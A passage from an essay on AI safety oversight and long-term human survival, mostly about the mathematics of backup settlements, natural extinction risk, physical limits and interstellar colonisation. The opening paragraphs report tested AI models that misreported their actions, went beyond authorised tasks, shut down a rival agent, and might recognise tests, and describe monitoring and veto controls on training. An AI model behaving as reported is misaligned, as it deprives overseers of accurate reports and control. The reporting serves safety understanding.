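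In September 2026, OpenAI called on developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards an AI for successful behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

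OpenAI's guidelines recommend secure test environments, tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do not cover how a model is used after training. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. A veto is a sensible precaution, but the managers might still be judging incomplete evidence.

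OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In some tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can find problems and that the company will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. It is much weaker evidence that models that pass the tests are safe. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on keeping models isolated.

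Anthropic describes its judgement of risk with words such as "low" and "unlikely". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company had rated this risk "very low" in February but raised the rating in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. One reason was how its models behaved in extreme tests. In an experiment where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

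Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the argument behind the August rating. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic itself identifies a possible shared weakness, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could undermine both its direct tests and its experience of earlier models.

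An outside review does not prove such a judgement correct either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

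OpenAI has since argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The company proposes shared limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they passed each threshold, starting with people's continued ability to monitor the models. This resembles the rule of running only programs that come with a proof, but OpenAI accepts that applying its standards would require some judgement.

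## Does spreading out make survival certain over unlimited time?

Trade, law, deterrents and proofs all leave some chance of failure each year, and even a small yearly chance adds up over a long enough time. But a civilisation with settlements around many stars could lose one to a disaster and resettle it from another, so humanity would end only if every settlement died at about the same time. In principle this could give humanity a good chance of lasting for ever, but not if any danger kept a constant chance, however small, of destroying all the settlements together.

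### Constant risk and falling risk

A civilisation that faces the same nonzero risk of extinction every century cannot last for ever. If that risk is 10 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving n centuries is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35 per cent after 10 centuries and 0.003 per cent after 100. If the risk is one in a million, humanity has an even chance of lasting another 69 million years.

To have any chance of lasting for ever, humanity needs a hazard rate that keeps falling. If the rate starts at 10 per cent and halves each century, the chance of surviving every century is:

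0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) measures the danger of such a sequence in "years at risk", the time a subject would have to live at the starting rate to face the same total danger. Here the infinite future is about as dangerous as two centuries with a 10 per cent risk in each, since 0.9² is also 0.81.

Even if the risk of extinction per century keeps falling towards zero, it may fall too slowly for humanity to have any chance of lasting for ever. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls to a half of its starting level in the second century, a third in the third and so on, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after 10,000 centuries and 9 per cent after ten billion, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risk instead falls to a quarter of its starting level in the second century, a ninth in the third, a sixteenth in the fourth and so on,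 humanity has an 84 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

Whether humanity has any chance of lasting for ever depends on whether the hazards, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …, add up to a finite number. Since 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ, the chance of surviving them all is at most e^−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some century add up to less than a half. The chance of dying out after that century is at most that total, so if humanity survives that long, it has a better than even chance of lasting for ever.

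The gambler who might never go broke has a falling hazard because his winnings pile up. A civilisation might get one by adding settlements.

### Backup copies

Sandberg and Armstrong worked out how many copies this would take. Their mathematics applies to anything people can copy, including settlements if humanity counts as surviving as long as one settlement does. It is less useful to the people in a settlement that dies. Eubanks remarks that copies don't help someone who wants to preserve an original oil painting.

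Each copy has a probability µ of being destroyed in a given period. The copies fail independently, and the survivors replace every lost copy before the next period begins. The probability that all N copies fail in the same period is therefore µᴺ. If µ is 10 per cent a century, the probability of losing all of ten copies in the same century is one in ten billion.

If the number of copies never changes, the hazard stays constant, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. With ten copies, though, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of survival after a trillion years.

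Now suppose the civilisation has one copy in the first century, two in the second, three in the third and so on. Its chance of lasting for ever is:

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … ≈ 0.89

Nearly all the danger comes in the first century, when there is only one copy. If the civilisation started with two, its chance of survival would be almost 99 per cent. Eubanks had already found the same effect with computer disks. If each disk has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, and the owner adds one disk a year and replaces any that fail, the data has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

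Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number of copies can grow far more slowly than this. Suppose that in period t the number of copies is the logarithm of t to some base a, which is the power to which a must be raised to give t. The hazard is then:

µ^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ µ) = 1 ÷ tˢ, where s = logₐ(1/µ)

The sum of 1 ÷ tˢ over all t is finite only when s is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/µ. The base a must also be greater than 1, or the number of copies would not grow. If µ is 0.1, any base between 1 and 10 works.

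The formula can give fractions of a copy, and it gives no copies in the first period, so a real schedule would have to start higher and round to whole numbers. For example, a civilisation could keep two copies for the first nine centuries, four for the next 90, six for the next 900, and so on. It would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever, and after a million centuries it would need only 14 copies.

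Slightly slower growth fails. Suppose the civilisation keeps one copy for 9 centuries, two for the next 90 centuries, three for the next 900, and so on, which corresponds to a base of exactly 10. It has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving each stage, and because there are infinitely many stages, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

### How fast must survivors replace what they lose?

Sandberg and Armstrong also calculate how much copying the scheme requires, and here their formula is wrong. They give the rate of copying in period n as:

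R = logₐ(n + 1) ÷ (µ logₐ n)

Over time this approaches 1/µ, which would be 10 if each copy had a 10 per cent chance of failing and 100 if it had a 1 per cent chance, so safer copies would need more copying. This result is wrong because the formula multiplies R by µN, the number of copies destroyed, instead of the number left to copy from.

The correct calculation starts from the losses. On average µN copies disappear in each period, so the survivors have to make that many to stand still, plus however many the schedule adds. For each existing copy, the number of new ones needed is:

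µ + [logₐ(n + 1) − logₐ n] ÷ logₐ n

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the rate approaches µ. A civilisation with 100 copies that loses 10 per cent of them a century would need to make about ten new ones a century. Sandberg and Armstrong are still right that the effort has a limit, but the effort is smaller than their formula implies.

Some centuries will be worse than average, though. If only one copy out of 100 survives, it has to replace the other 99 before the next period begins. Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying is much faster than destruction, which is reasonable for computer files but may not be for settlements around distant stars.

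Suppose it takes ten centuries to notice that a settlement has died, send a ship and build a new one. A settlement with a 10 per cent chance of dying each century has a 65 per cent chance of dying in that time. If there are ten such settlements, the chance of losing them all is about 1.4 per cent. If dead settlements were replaced every century, that chance would be about one in a billion over the same ten centuries. A civilisation that began with one settlement, then replaced its losses and added another settlement every ten centuries, would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting for ever, compared with 89 per cent if it did both every century.

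Archivists have a similar problem. An article in Communications of the ACM advises people who want permanent digital records to isolate the copies in different "failure domains" and monitor them, since a copy that nobody checks may have failed years ago.

### If each settlement becomes safer

Settlements might also become safer as their people learn to deal with local dangers. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a risk to each copy that falls over time as k ÷ tᵅ, where a larger α means a faster fall. They conclude that if α is less than 1, the number of copies still has to grow logarithmically. This conclusion holds only if repairs become less and less frequent.

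If the survivors make repairs at fixed intervals, the chance of losing all N copies in period t is:

(k ÷ tᵅ)ᴺ = kᴺ ÷ tᵅᴺ

The sum of these hazards is finite whenever αN is greater than 1, so any fixed number of copies above 1/α gives some chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the risk to each settlement in century t is 10 per cent divided by the square root of t, so α is a half. One settlement is bound to die eventually, and so are two, though two would probably last an extremely long time. Three have a 99.7 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

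Sandberg and Armstrong get a different answer because they rescale time so that each unit contains the same amount of risk. As the risk falls, each unit covers a longer stretch of ordinary time. In this example, a unit containing 10 per cent risk lasts one century at first but about 100 by the 10,000th century. If survivors repaired their losses only once per unit, the risk between repairs would never fall, and they would need more and more copies. But Sandberg and Armstrong also say that a single backup is enough when α is 1, which fits the simpler rule.

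### A danger that strikes every copy

All these results assume that settlements fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each century of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once. The chance of surviving n centuries is then at most 0.999ⁿ. After 10,000 centuries, or a million years, that limit is about 0.005 per cent, however many settlements exist.

The table shows how this changes the earlier results. Each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of dying in any century.

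| Arrangement | After 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | After 10,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One settlement | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| Ten settlements, losses replaced | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 0 |
| Start with one, add one each century | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| The same, with a 0.1% common-mode risk | 88% | 81% | 0.004% | 0 |

Spreading out cannot by itself guarantee indefinite survival, mainly because of common-mode risks, which can destroy every copy at once. Sandberg and Armstrong make this point and expect such risks to matter more in practice than the bad luck of losing every copy separately. Eubanks agrees, giving the example of a giant comet that might hit the planet where all the copies live. That comet would not hit settlements around other stars, so how much settlement helps depends on which real dangers are common-mode.

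The first few settlements would still be very valuable. In this example, the total hazard is about 10.1 per cent a century with one settlement, about 0.2 per cent with three, and 0.101 per cent with five. Going from one settlement to five therefore raises humanity's average survival time from about ten centuries to about 990, while a billion more settlements would raise it only to 1,000.

Partly shared dangers are much less of a problem. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which some copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent. If half of them share a fate, 18 copies give as much protection as ten independent ones. More copies can overcome this sort of weakness because the chance of losing everything still falls towards zero as their number grows. (They also mention that a large collection of copies might attract terrorists, in which case adding copies could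 increase the danger.)

The repair system can itself be a common-mode risk, because it might fail to detect that copies have died or might replace them with faulty ones. Sandberg and Armstrong propose using several independent repair systems, with a further system to replace any that break, and slowly adding more over time. They think this could deal with faults inside the scheme but not with dangers from outside it.

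To have a chance of lasting for ever, people would have to keep reducing the common-mode risk. If they halved the 0.1 per cent risk every 100 centuries, they would have an 82 per cent chance of escaping that danger for ever. Adding more settlements would not reduce this risk. Eubanks distinguishes between surviving by "being many" and by "being smart", and reducing common-mode risk would require being smart. People would have to foresee dangers that no settlement had yet met, because the first such disaster would destroy every settlement.

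Eubanks thinks a single intelligent civilisation would find this hard, partly because it would have to predict its own behaviour. A civilisation that could redesign itself might one day remove its own desire to survive. He argues from Turing's halting problem that no general method can tell whether a self-modifying system will eventually do this, though he accepts that people may be able to predict a particular system's behaviour. He then proposes lowering the estimated chance of survival for every such system by an unknown amount, based on the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. This step is weak because a civilisation is not a randomly chosen program.

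No one knows whether there is a constant common-mode risk to all settlements, either. If there were an even chance that the risk was 0.1 per cent a century and an even chance that it was zero, humanity would have about a 50 per cent chance of escaping it for 10,000 centuries, and about the same chance of escaping it for ever. Each century that passed safely would be slight evidence that the risk was zero.

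### What humanity's past says about natural risk

Humanity's own history provides some evidence of this kind. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of that history to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has discovered. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate were r, the chance of lasting that long would be:

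e^(−200,000 r)

If the risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so they think the true rate is probably lower than that too. If they count the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

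These are upper limits, and the actual rate could be far lower. Over a century, they come to about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. If the actual rate were as high as even the lowest limit and never fell, humanity would have about a 0.001 per cent chance of surviving another ten million years.

Only species that survive can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, any species that counts its years will find a long history behind it, however lucky it was to survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias and found that it is small if science can arise early by chance. For example, if human species usually died out within 1,000 years, most of the few that lived to study their past would have developed science unusually fast, so they would find a short history. In the simplest model, the bias loosens the limits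 by less than a factor of two.

The bias is serious only if an early start is practically impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this, because modern behaviour such as making art appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. They also compared their limits with other evidence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions may happen about every 17,000 years, a rate close to the highest of their limits, but people survived the worst eruption of the past two million years.

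None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, because earlier humans did not face them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest of their limits on natural risk. The 1-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, but they conclude that people probably now face more danger from their own inventions than from nature. Spreading to other stars would not remove that danger, because settlers would take the inventions with them.

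### The limits of space and matter

Physics also limits how many copies a civilisation could make. Nothing travels faster than light, so settlements can fill only a sphere whose radius grows by at most one light year a year. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the number of copies can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time, though this is still far faster than the scheme needs.

The expansion of the universe sets a firmer limit. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that if the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard theory predicts, nothing that leaves the Earth today can reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The number of copies would therefore have to stop growing eventually, and any fixed number of copies will all fail given enough time.

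The risk of every settlement dying in the same century by coincidence would hardly matter by itself. If 10²¹ stars each had an independent settlement with a 10 per cent chance of dying in a century, the chance of losing them all in the same century would be one in a number with a billion trillion zeros. Almost any other danger would end the civilisation first.

A more serious difficulty is that distant settlements would lose the ability to replace one another. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the greatest distance light can still travel as a budget, D. Suppose ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance R. The journey uses up R ÷ v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the new colony and home then uses R, so the number of messages n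 satisfies:

R ÷ v + nR = D

If ships travel at nearly the speed of light, colonies could send a message home only from within half the distance the ships could reach. Colonies in the outer seven-eighths of the settled volume could therefore never contact home, and home could not send them help. Colonies in even the nearest large galaxy outside our own group could exchange only about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before the expansion of the universe cut them off.

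Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years every group of galaxies will be isolated from every other. Settlements within our own group of 55 galaxies could still replace one another, but they could not resettle another group whose people had died. But isolation would also prevent a disaster in one group from spreading to the rest.

Settlements that nobody replaces add surprisingly little survival time. If a billion isolated settlements each had a 10 per cent chance of dying out every century, the last would probably be gone after roughly 200 centuries. A group with many settlements would last much longer, because they could rebuild one another.

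All the settlements would eventually run short of energy. New stars may keep forming for 1 to 100 trillion years, and the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. After that, people or digital minds would have to live on stored energy or other sources, such as matter falling into black holes. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that life could make a finite store of energy last for ever by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, so a colder computer can do more with the same supply.

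Ord gives two reasons that this would fail under the standard theory. The temperature stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of erasures. Some schemes for eternal life also need a structure that grows without limit, but anything more than about 17 billion light years away could never return. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman conclude that eternal conscious life made of matter is implausible in any universe, though they leave open whether strong gravity might somehow let life or information escape into a new one.

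Matter may not last. Theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons, which are part of every atom, might decay. If they do, every settlement and backup would eventually fall apart. Sandberg and Armstrong call the instability of matter "the ultimate common-mode risk".

Physicists look for such decays at Super-Kamiokande, a tank in Japan that holds 50,000 tonnes of water. The water contains about 1.7 × 10³⁴ protons, so if the average proton lasted 10³³ years, about 17 would decay every year. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, looked for two kinds of decay and found one possible event of each, which is consistent with the background from other particles. They conclude that protons last at least 7.2 × 10³³ years before decaying in the first way and 4.5 × 10³³ years before decaying in the second. *Search for proton decay via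 p→e+η and p→μ+η* (2024) sets a limit of 1.4 × 10³⁴ years for another kind, and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (September 2026) reports no significant sign of decay.

These results show that protons last a very long time, but not that they last forever. If protons do decay, an object with the Sun's mass would lose its last one after about 130 average proton lifetimes, for the same reason that a billion settlements soon die out if lost ones aren't replaced.

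The limits on distance could disappear if the standard theory is wrong. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that the boundary beyond which events can never affect us exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says that if the acceleration eventually stopped, travellers could in principle reach any number of galaxies. But by the time they arrived at most of them, the matter there might have decayed into a few scattered particles, and collecting these would take more energy than the particles could supply. Ord thinks Dyson's scheme might just be possible in such a universe.

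## Could people live around other stars without help?

Extra settlements protect humanity only if each can survive the loss of the others. If shipments from Earth stopped, a town on Mars that imported its medicines and computer chips would last only until its stores ran out. Some models of space colonies do not address this problem. In *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), a colony counts as stable if its population stays at ten or more, or returns to that level within a year and a half, the time between supply ships from Earth.

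Settlers around another star would have to be independent from the day they left, because nobody could send them supplies quickly. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away. A call for help would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to bring a replacement part.

They would also have to be independent before the disaster. Suppose Earth's population has a 1 per cent chance of dying out in the next century, and an independent settlement would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving such a disaster. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculates that a settlement that was already independent would cut humanity's risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points, while one that took 30 years to become independent would cut it by only 0.63 points.

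### Water, food and spare parts

Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates what 1,000 people would need to live away from Earth. They would use about 4 tonnes of water a day. If they recovered 98 per cent of it, they would lose 29 tonnes a year, and a reserve of 200 tonnes would last less than seven years. If they recovered 99.9 per cent, the reserve would last 137 years, but a 400-year voyage would still use up about 600 tonnes. The crew would have to bring all of that water with them, whereas settlers beside an icy moon could dig up more.

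*Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships* (2019) favours farming on board, which prevents vitamin deficiency, recycles waste and renews the air. But farming takes a lot of space. The same research team estimates that 500 people eating a mixed diet with meat and dairy would need 0.45 square kilometres of artificial land, or 900 square metres each.

Turyshev allows 30 tonnes of equipment per resident, from crop lamps to machine tools. The settlers would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per person every year to replace what wears out and provide for population growth of 1 per cent a year. Making it themselves would raise their electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

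If their factory were too small, the settlers would never have enough equipment. If they started with 3,000 tonnes and made 1,000 tonnes a year, their stock would level off at about 20,000 tonnes, because by then everything they made would replace what wore out. They needed 30,000 tonnes, which they would reach in about 13 years if they made 3,000 tonnes a year.

Travellers to another star could not rely on packing enough spares. Suppose a settlement has 20 pumps that each last 30 years on average. Turyshev's formula gives a better than 99 per cent chance that eight spares will be enough for five years. For a voyage of 423 years, they would need more than 300 by the same formula, and the last of them would have to work after four centuries in storage. The travellers would need to make new pumps and new pump-making machines. Turyshev warns that a factory could make 99 per cent of its products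 by weight and still depend on imports for the last 1 per cent, such as electronics, seals or drug ingredients. AI systems would face the same difficulty if they tried to do without people.

### How many people?

Published estimates of the smallest viable group run from about 100 people to 44,000. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) arrived at 98 using a program that simulates each crew member's life, with random selection of who has children together, who is infertile and who dies early. For each crew size, they simulated a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri 100 times, allowing no inbreeding and including a plague that killed 30 per cent of the crew 2,500 years into the voyage. About half the voyages succeeded with 50 people at the start, 94 to 98 per cent with 68, and all of them with 98.

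The rules about births mattered more than the number of founders. When women had two children on average, regardless of how much room was left, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. The crew of 98 did better because women had three children on average until the ship was 90 per cent full, then stopped. The ship could hold 500, so the population grew to about 450 long before the plague struck.

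Marin and Beluffi call 98 people a lower limit. Their program leaves out harmful mutations and genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants that affects small populations most. All 100 of their simulations succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked whether a group on Mars would have enough time to do all the necessary work. Someone living there alone would have to farm, purify water, smelt iron and make solar cells. The hours that Salotti lists for these and other tasks add up to about 59,000 in a Martian year, which is only about 16,500 hours long. But people can share much of the work. If a job takes one person r hours, he assumes that in a group of n people each has to spend:

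r ÷ nᵅ

The exponent α is larger for jobs that are easier to share. Managing the air supply, for example, takes a lone settler 380 hours and has an α of 0.7, so in a group of 100 each person spends about 15 hours on it.

Salotti concludes that 110 people would have enough time, but his calculation contains a mistake. He bases the time available for work on the 10 hours a day that people spend sleeping, eating and washing, when he should have used the other 14. The hours in his tables give a minimum of about 93 people with the mistake corrected and about 250 without the correction, so neither matches his figure of 110. He describes that figure as a rough estimate, and many of the hours are little more than guesses. For example, he puts the chemical industry at 5,640 hours, plus or minus 3,800. He also assumes that the settlers can survive without computers or robots, which shortens the list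 of things they have to make.

The anthropologist Cameron Smith reached much higher numbers in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). For a voyage of about 150 years, or five generations, he concluded that a population of 14,000 to 44,000 would arrive in good health, and he recommended 40,000. He allowed for mutation and genetic drift, and expected at least one severe catastrophe on the way. According to Space.com's *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*, he asked in a talk to a NASA working group whether travellers wanted to "just squeak by" or to go in good health.

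Smith and Marin later discussed their disagreement in a joint paper, *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020). They explain that Marin was looking for the smallest crew that could make the journey, while Smith wanted a wide margin of safety. On Earth, a small band that suffers a disaster can move away or marry into neighbouring groups, but a ship has no neighbours. They propose a ship of about 4,000 people in eight villages, separated enough that one village could be quarantined from the rest. Much of the gap between 98 and 40,000 therefore comes from how much risk each researcher would accept.

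Genetic estimates are a poor guide to how many people an industry needs. Frozen donated embryos would weigh very little and could give a tiny crew almost all the genetic diversity it lacked, but they would not help the crew make computer chips. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people may sustain today's AI systems. Many of these people have skills that take years to learn. Hein and colleagues say that nobody knows how large a population must be to pass on its essential knowledge for generations.

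Settlers could live with simpler technology, as Salotti's do, but a sealed habitat would limit how much they could simplify. Unlike farmers on Earth, they would need pumps, sensors and airtight seals to keep breathing for as long as they lived there. A small settlement would therefore need machines to do most of its industrial work.

### Trials in sealed habitats

The longest trial of a sealed habitat lasted two years. Eight people entered Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona, in September 1991. They grew most of their own food but lost a lot of weight. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Over 16 months, oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump more in. A second crew stayed for about six months in 1994.

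Smaller and simpler habitats have kept their air in better balance. In BIOS-3, an underground facility in Siberia, three people spent 180 days in 1972 and 1973 breathing air that algae and crops renewed. They recycled most of their water, but stored their solid waste and brought in dried meat. At Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing, two groups of four students took turns living inside for a total of 370 days, ending in May 2018. The organisers reported that the system recycled about 98 per cent of its materials.

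These trials suggest that a closed habitat can recycle its air and water for about a year. They provide very little evidence about whether a habitat could survive without outside help, because all three relied on electricity and equipment from outside. None lasted long enough for a child to grow up inside. Turyshev calculates that it would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a habitat has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century. Running 300 identical habitats for 100 years each would provide that much experience. The longest stays in Biosphere 2, BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1 add up to about three and a half years.

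Builders could learn faster by testing parts, causing failures on purpose and seeing how quickly crews recovered, much as engineers do for nuclear power stations, but they have no such shortcut for studying human development. Nobody knows whether pregnancy and childhood would proceed normally in low gravity. In one set of experiments on mice, the weakest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions was 67 per cent of Earth's, while Mars has 38 per cent. A ship could avoid the problem by spinning, but at two turns a minute it would need a radius of 224 metres to imitate Earth's gravity.

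### The journey

Marin and Beluffi calculated their 6,300-year journey from the top speed of NASA's Parker Solar Probe, about 200 kilometres a second. The probe reaches that speed only as it falls past the Sun, and no present spacecraft could leave the solar system that fast. Voyager 1, which is leaving, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need about 74,000 years to cover the same distance. *HERITAGE* (2017), which describes an earlier version of Marin's program, gives a journey time of 423 years at 1 per cent of the speed of light.

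At these speeds, a ship's kinetic energy is about ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so going ten times faster takes about 100 times as much energy. The table compares the energy per tonne with the 20 terawatts that people now use.

| Speed | Time to Proxima Centauri | Energy per tonne | Time the world takes to use that much energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km a second | 6,300 years | 2 × 10¹³ joules | 1 second |
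| 1% of light speed | 423 years | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules | Just under 4 minutes |
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | A little over 6 hours |

These figures leave out engine losses and the energy needed to accelerate the fuel and to stop, but they still show why weight matters. A "world ship" is a self-contained vessel on which many generations would live and die. Hein and colleagues list one design that would carry 100,000 people and weigh 10 million tonnes without fuel. Getting it to 1 per cent of light speed would take as much energy as the world now uses in 71 years, and getting it to 10 per cent would take more than 7,000 years' worth.

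A ship that could keep its passengers alive for four centuries without help would be a refuge from a disaster on Earth soon after it left.

Hein and colleagues expect a world ship to become affordable some time between 2300 and 3000. They put the cost at about 10¹⁶ dollars, roughly 90 times what the world now produces in a year. If people spent no more than 1 per cent of one year's output on it, the economy would have to grow to nearly 9,000 times its current size. That would take about 460 years at 2 per cent annual growth, but only about 13 years if robots doubled output every year, so the date depends heavily on AI.

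In 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 2248 as their median date for the first interstellar mission. They put a 25 per cent chance on a date before 2116 and another 25 per cent on a date after 2500. However, a mission could be much smaller than a world ship and might not leave anyone able to survive without help. Turyshev thinks nobody can yet put a date on a settlement that is fully independent of Earth, even within the solar system.

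### Crews, embryos and digital minds

The cheapest way to get people to another star may be to send a ship carrying almost nothing that needs food or air. Hein and colleagues compared several kinds of ship and ranked the world ship last for mass, journey time, energy and development cost. A ship with hibernating passengers would need less room and food, but when Hein and colleagues wrote, doctors had kept people in a comparable state for less than an hour.

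A "seed ship" would carry frozen embryos, which weigh almost nothing. Hein and colleagues consider this the most mature of the technologies they compare, but that seems right only for the freezing. In 2025 an American woman gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen for about 30 years, not far short of the 42 years it would take to reach Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed. But a seed ship would have no woman to carry the child, so machines would have to build a habitat, grow the embryos in artificial wombs, and feed, comfort and teach the children. Artificial wombs have kept premature lambs alive for a few weeks, which is much less difficult than growing a baby from an embryo.

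Hein and colleagues rank the seed ship last for passing on knowledge because it would have no adults on board to teach the children. The first generation would learn everything from AI systems, including how to repair the air supply and what people on Earth had thought about right and wrong. If the systems taught them badly, no adult would be there to notice. The children might eventually take control of the systems, but only if the systems had taught them how.

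A ship of uploaded minds would carry experienced adults who needed no farm or air supply and could pause themselves for the journey. Nobody yet knows how to upload a human mind. Scientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, but a human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone is not a working mind. A settlement of uploads would count as human survival only under definitions like Bostrom's.

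Uploads could direct robots themselves, so they might depend on AI less than children from a seed ship would. But they would need a steady supply of new chips, and any AI system that controlled their computers could delete or alter the uploads. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that a machine civilisation does not need an Earth-like home, but predicts that such a civilisation's early industry in space would keep importing precision parts from Earth. Uploads would have to make those parts at their new star before the ones they brought failed.

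People could also travel as a radio signal, which would reach Proxima Centauri in 4.2 years. Hein and colleagues rank this method best for mass, journey time, energy and safety. But someone would first have to build a receiver and computers there. Unless other people had already made the trip, robots would have to do this, running an industry on their own. Making the journey easier for people would therefore make them rely more on machines that could keep running without them.

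A living crew would have the best chance of managing without AI, but it would still find this hard. Hein and colleagues report that a world ship would have to replace three parts a second to be 99.99 per cent reliable, and they conclude that only an automated system with advanced AI could keep up. If everyone in a crew of 100,000 did the work by hand, each person would have to find and replace two or three parts a day. For 85 per cent reliability, the ship would need only one replacement every 20 seconds, or one a day for every 23 people. The crew might manage this if they could also make the parts.

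Settlers would have to keep doing their own repairs for centuries, even though a machine could do the work faster. Each generation would have to train thousands of children as mechanics, and any generation could decide that this wasted their lives and give the job to AI. Their grandchildren would then be unable to maintain the systems they depended on, like the people of the imagined city who could no longer repair their grid, but they would have nowhere else to go.

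## Which dangers would distant settlements escape?

Even a self-sufficient settlement might not survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. People on Mars would be safe from an asteroid that struck Earth, but perhaps not from a hostile AI that could build spacecraft. Distance protects people only from dangers that cannot cross it, or that cross it slowly enough for people to prepare.

### The insurance argument

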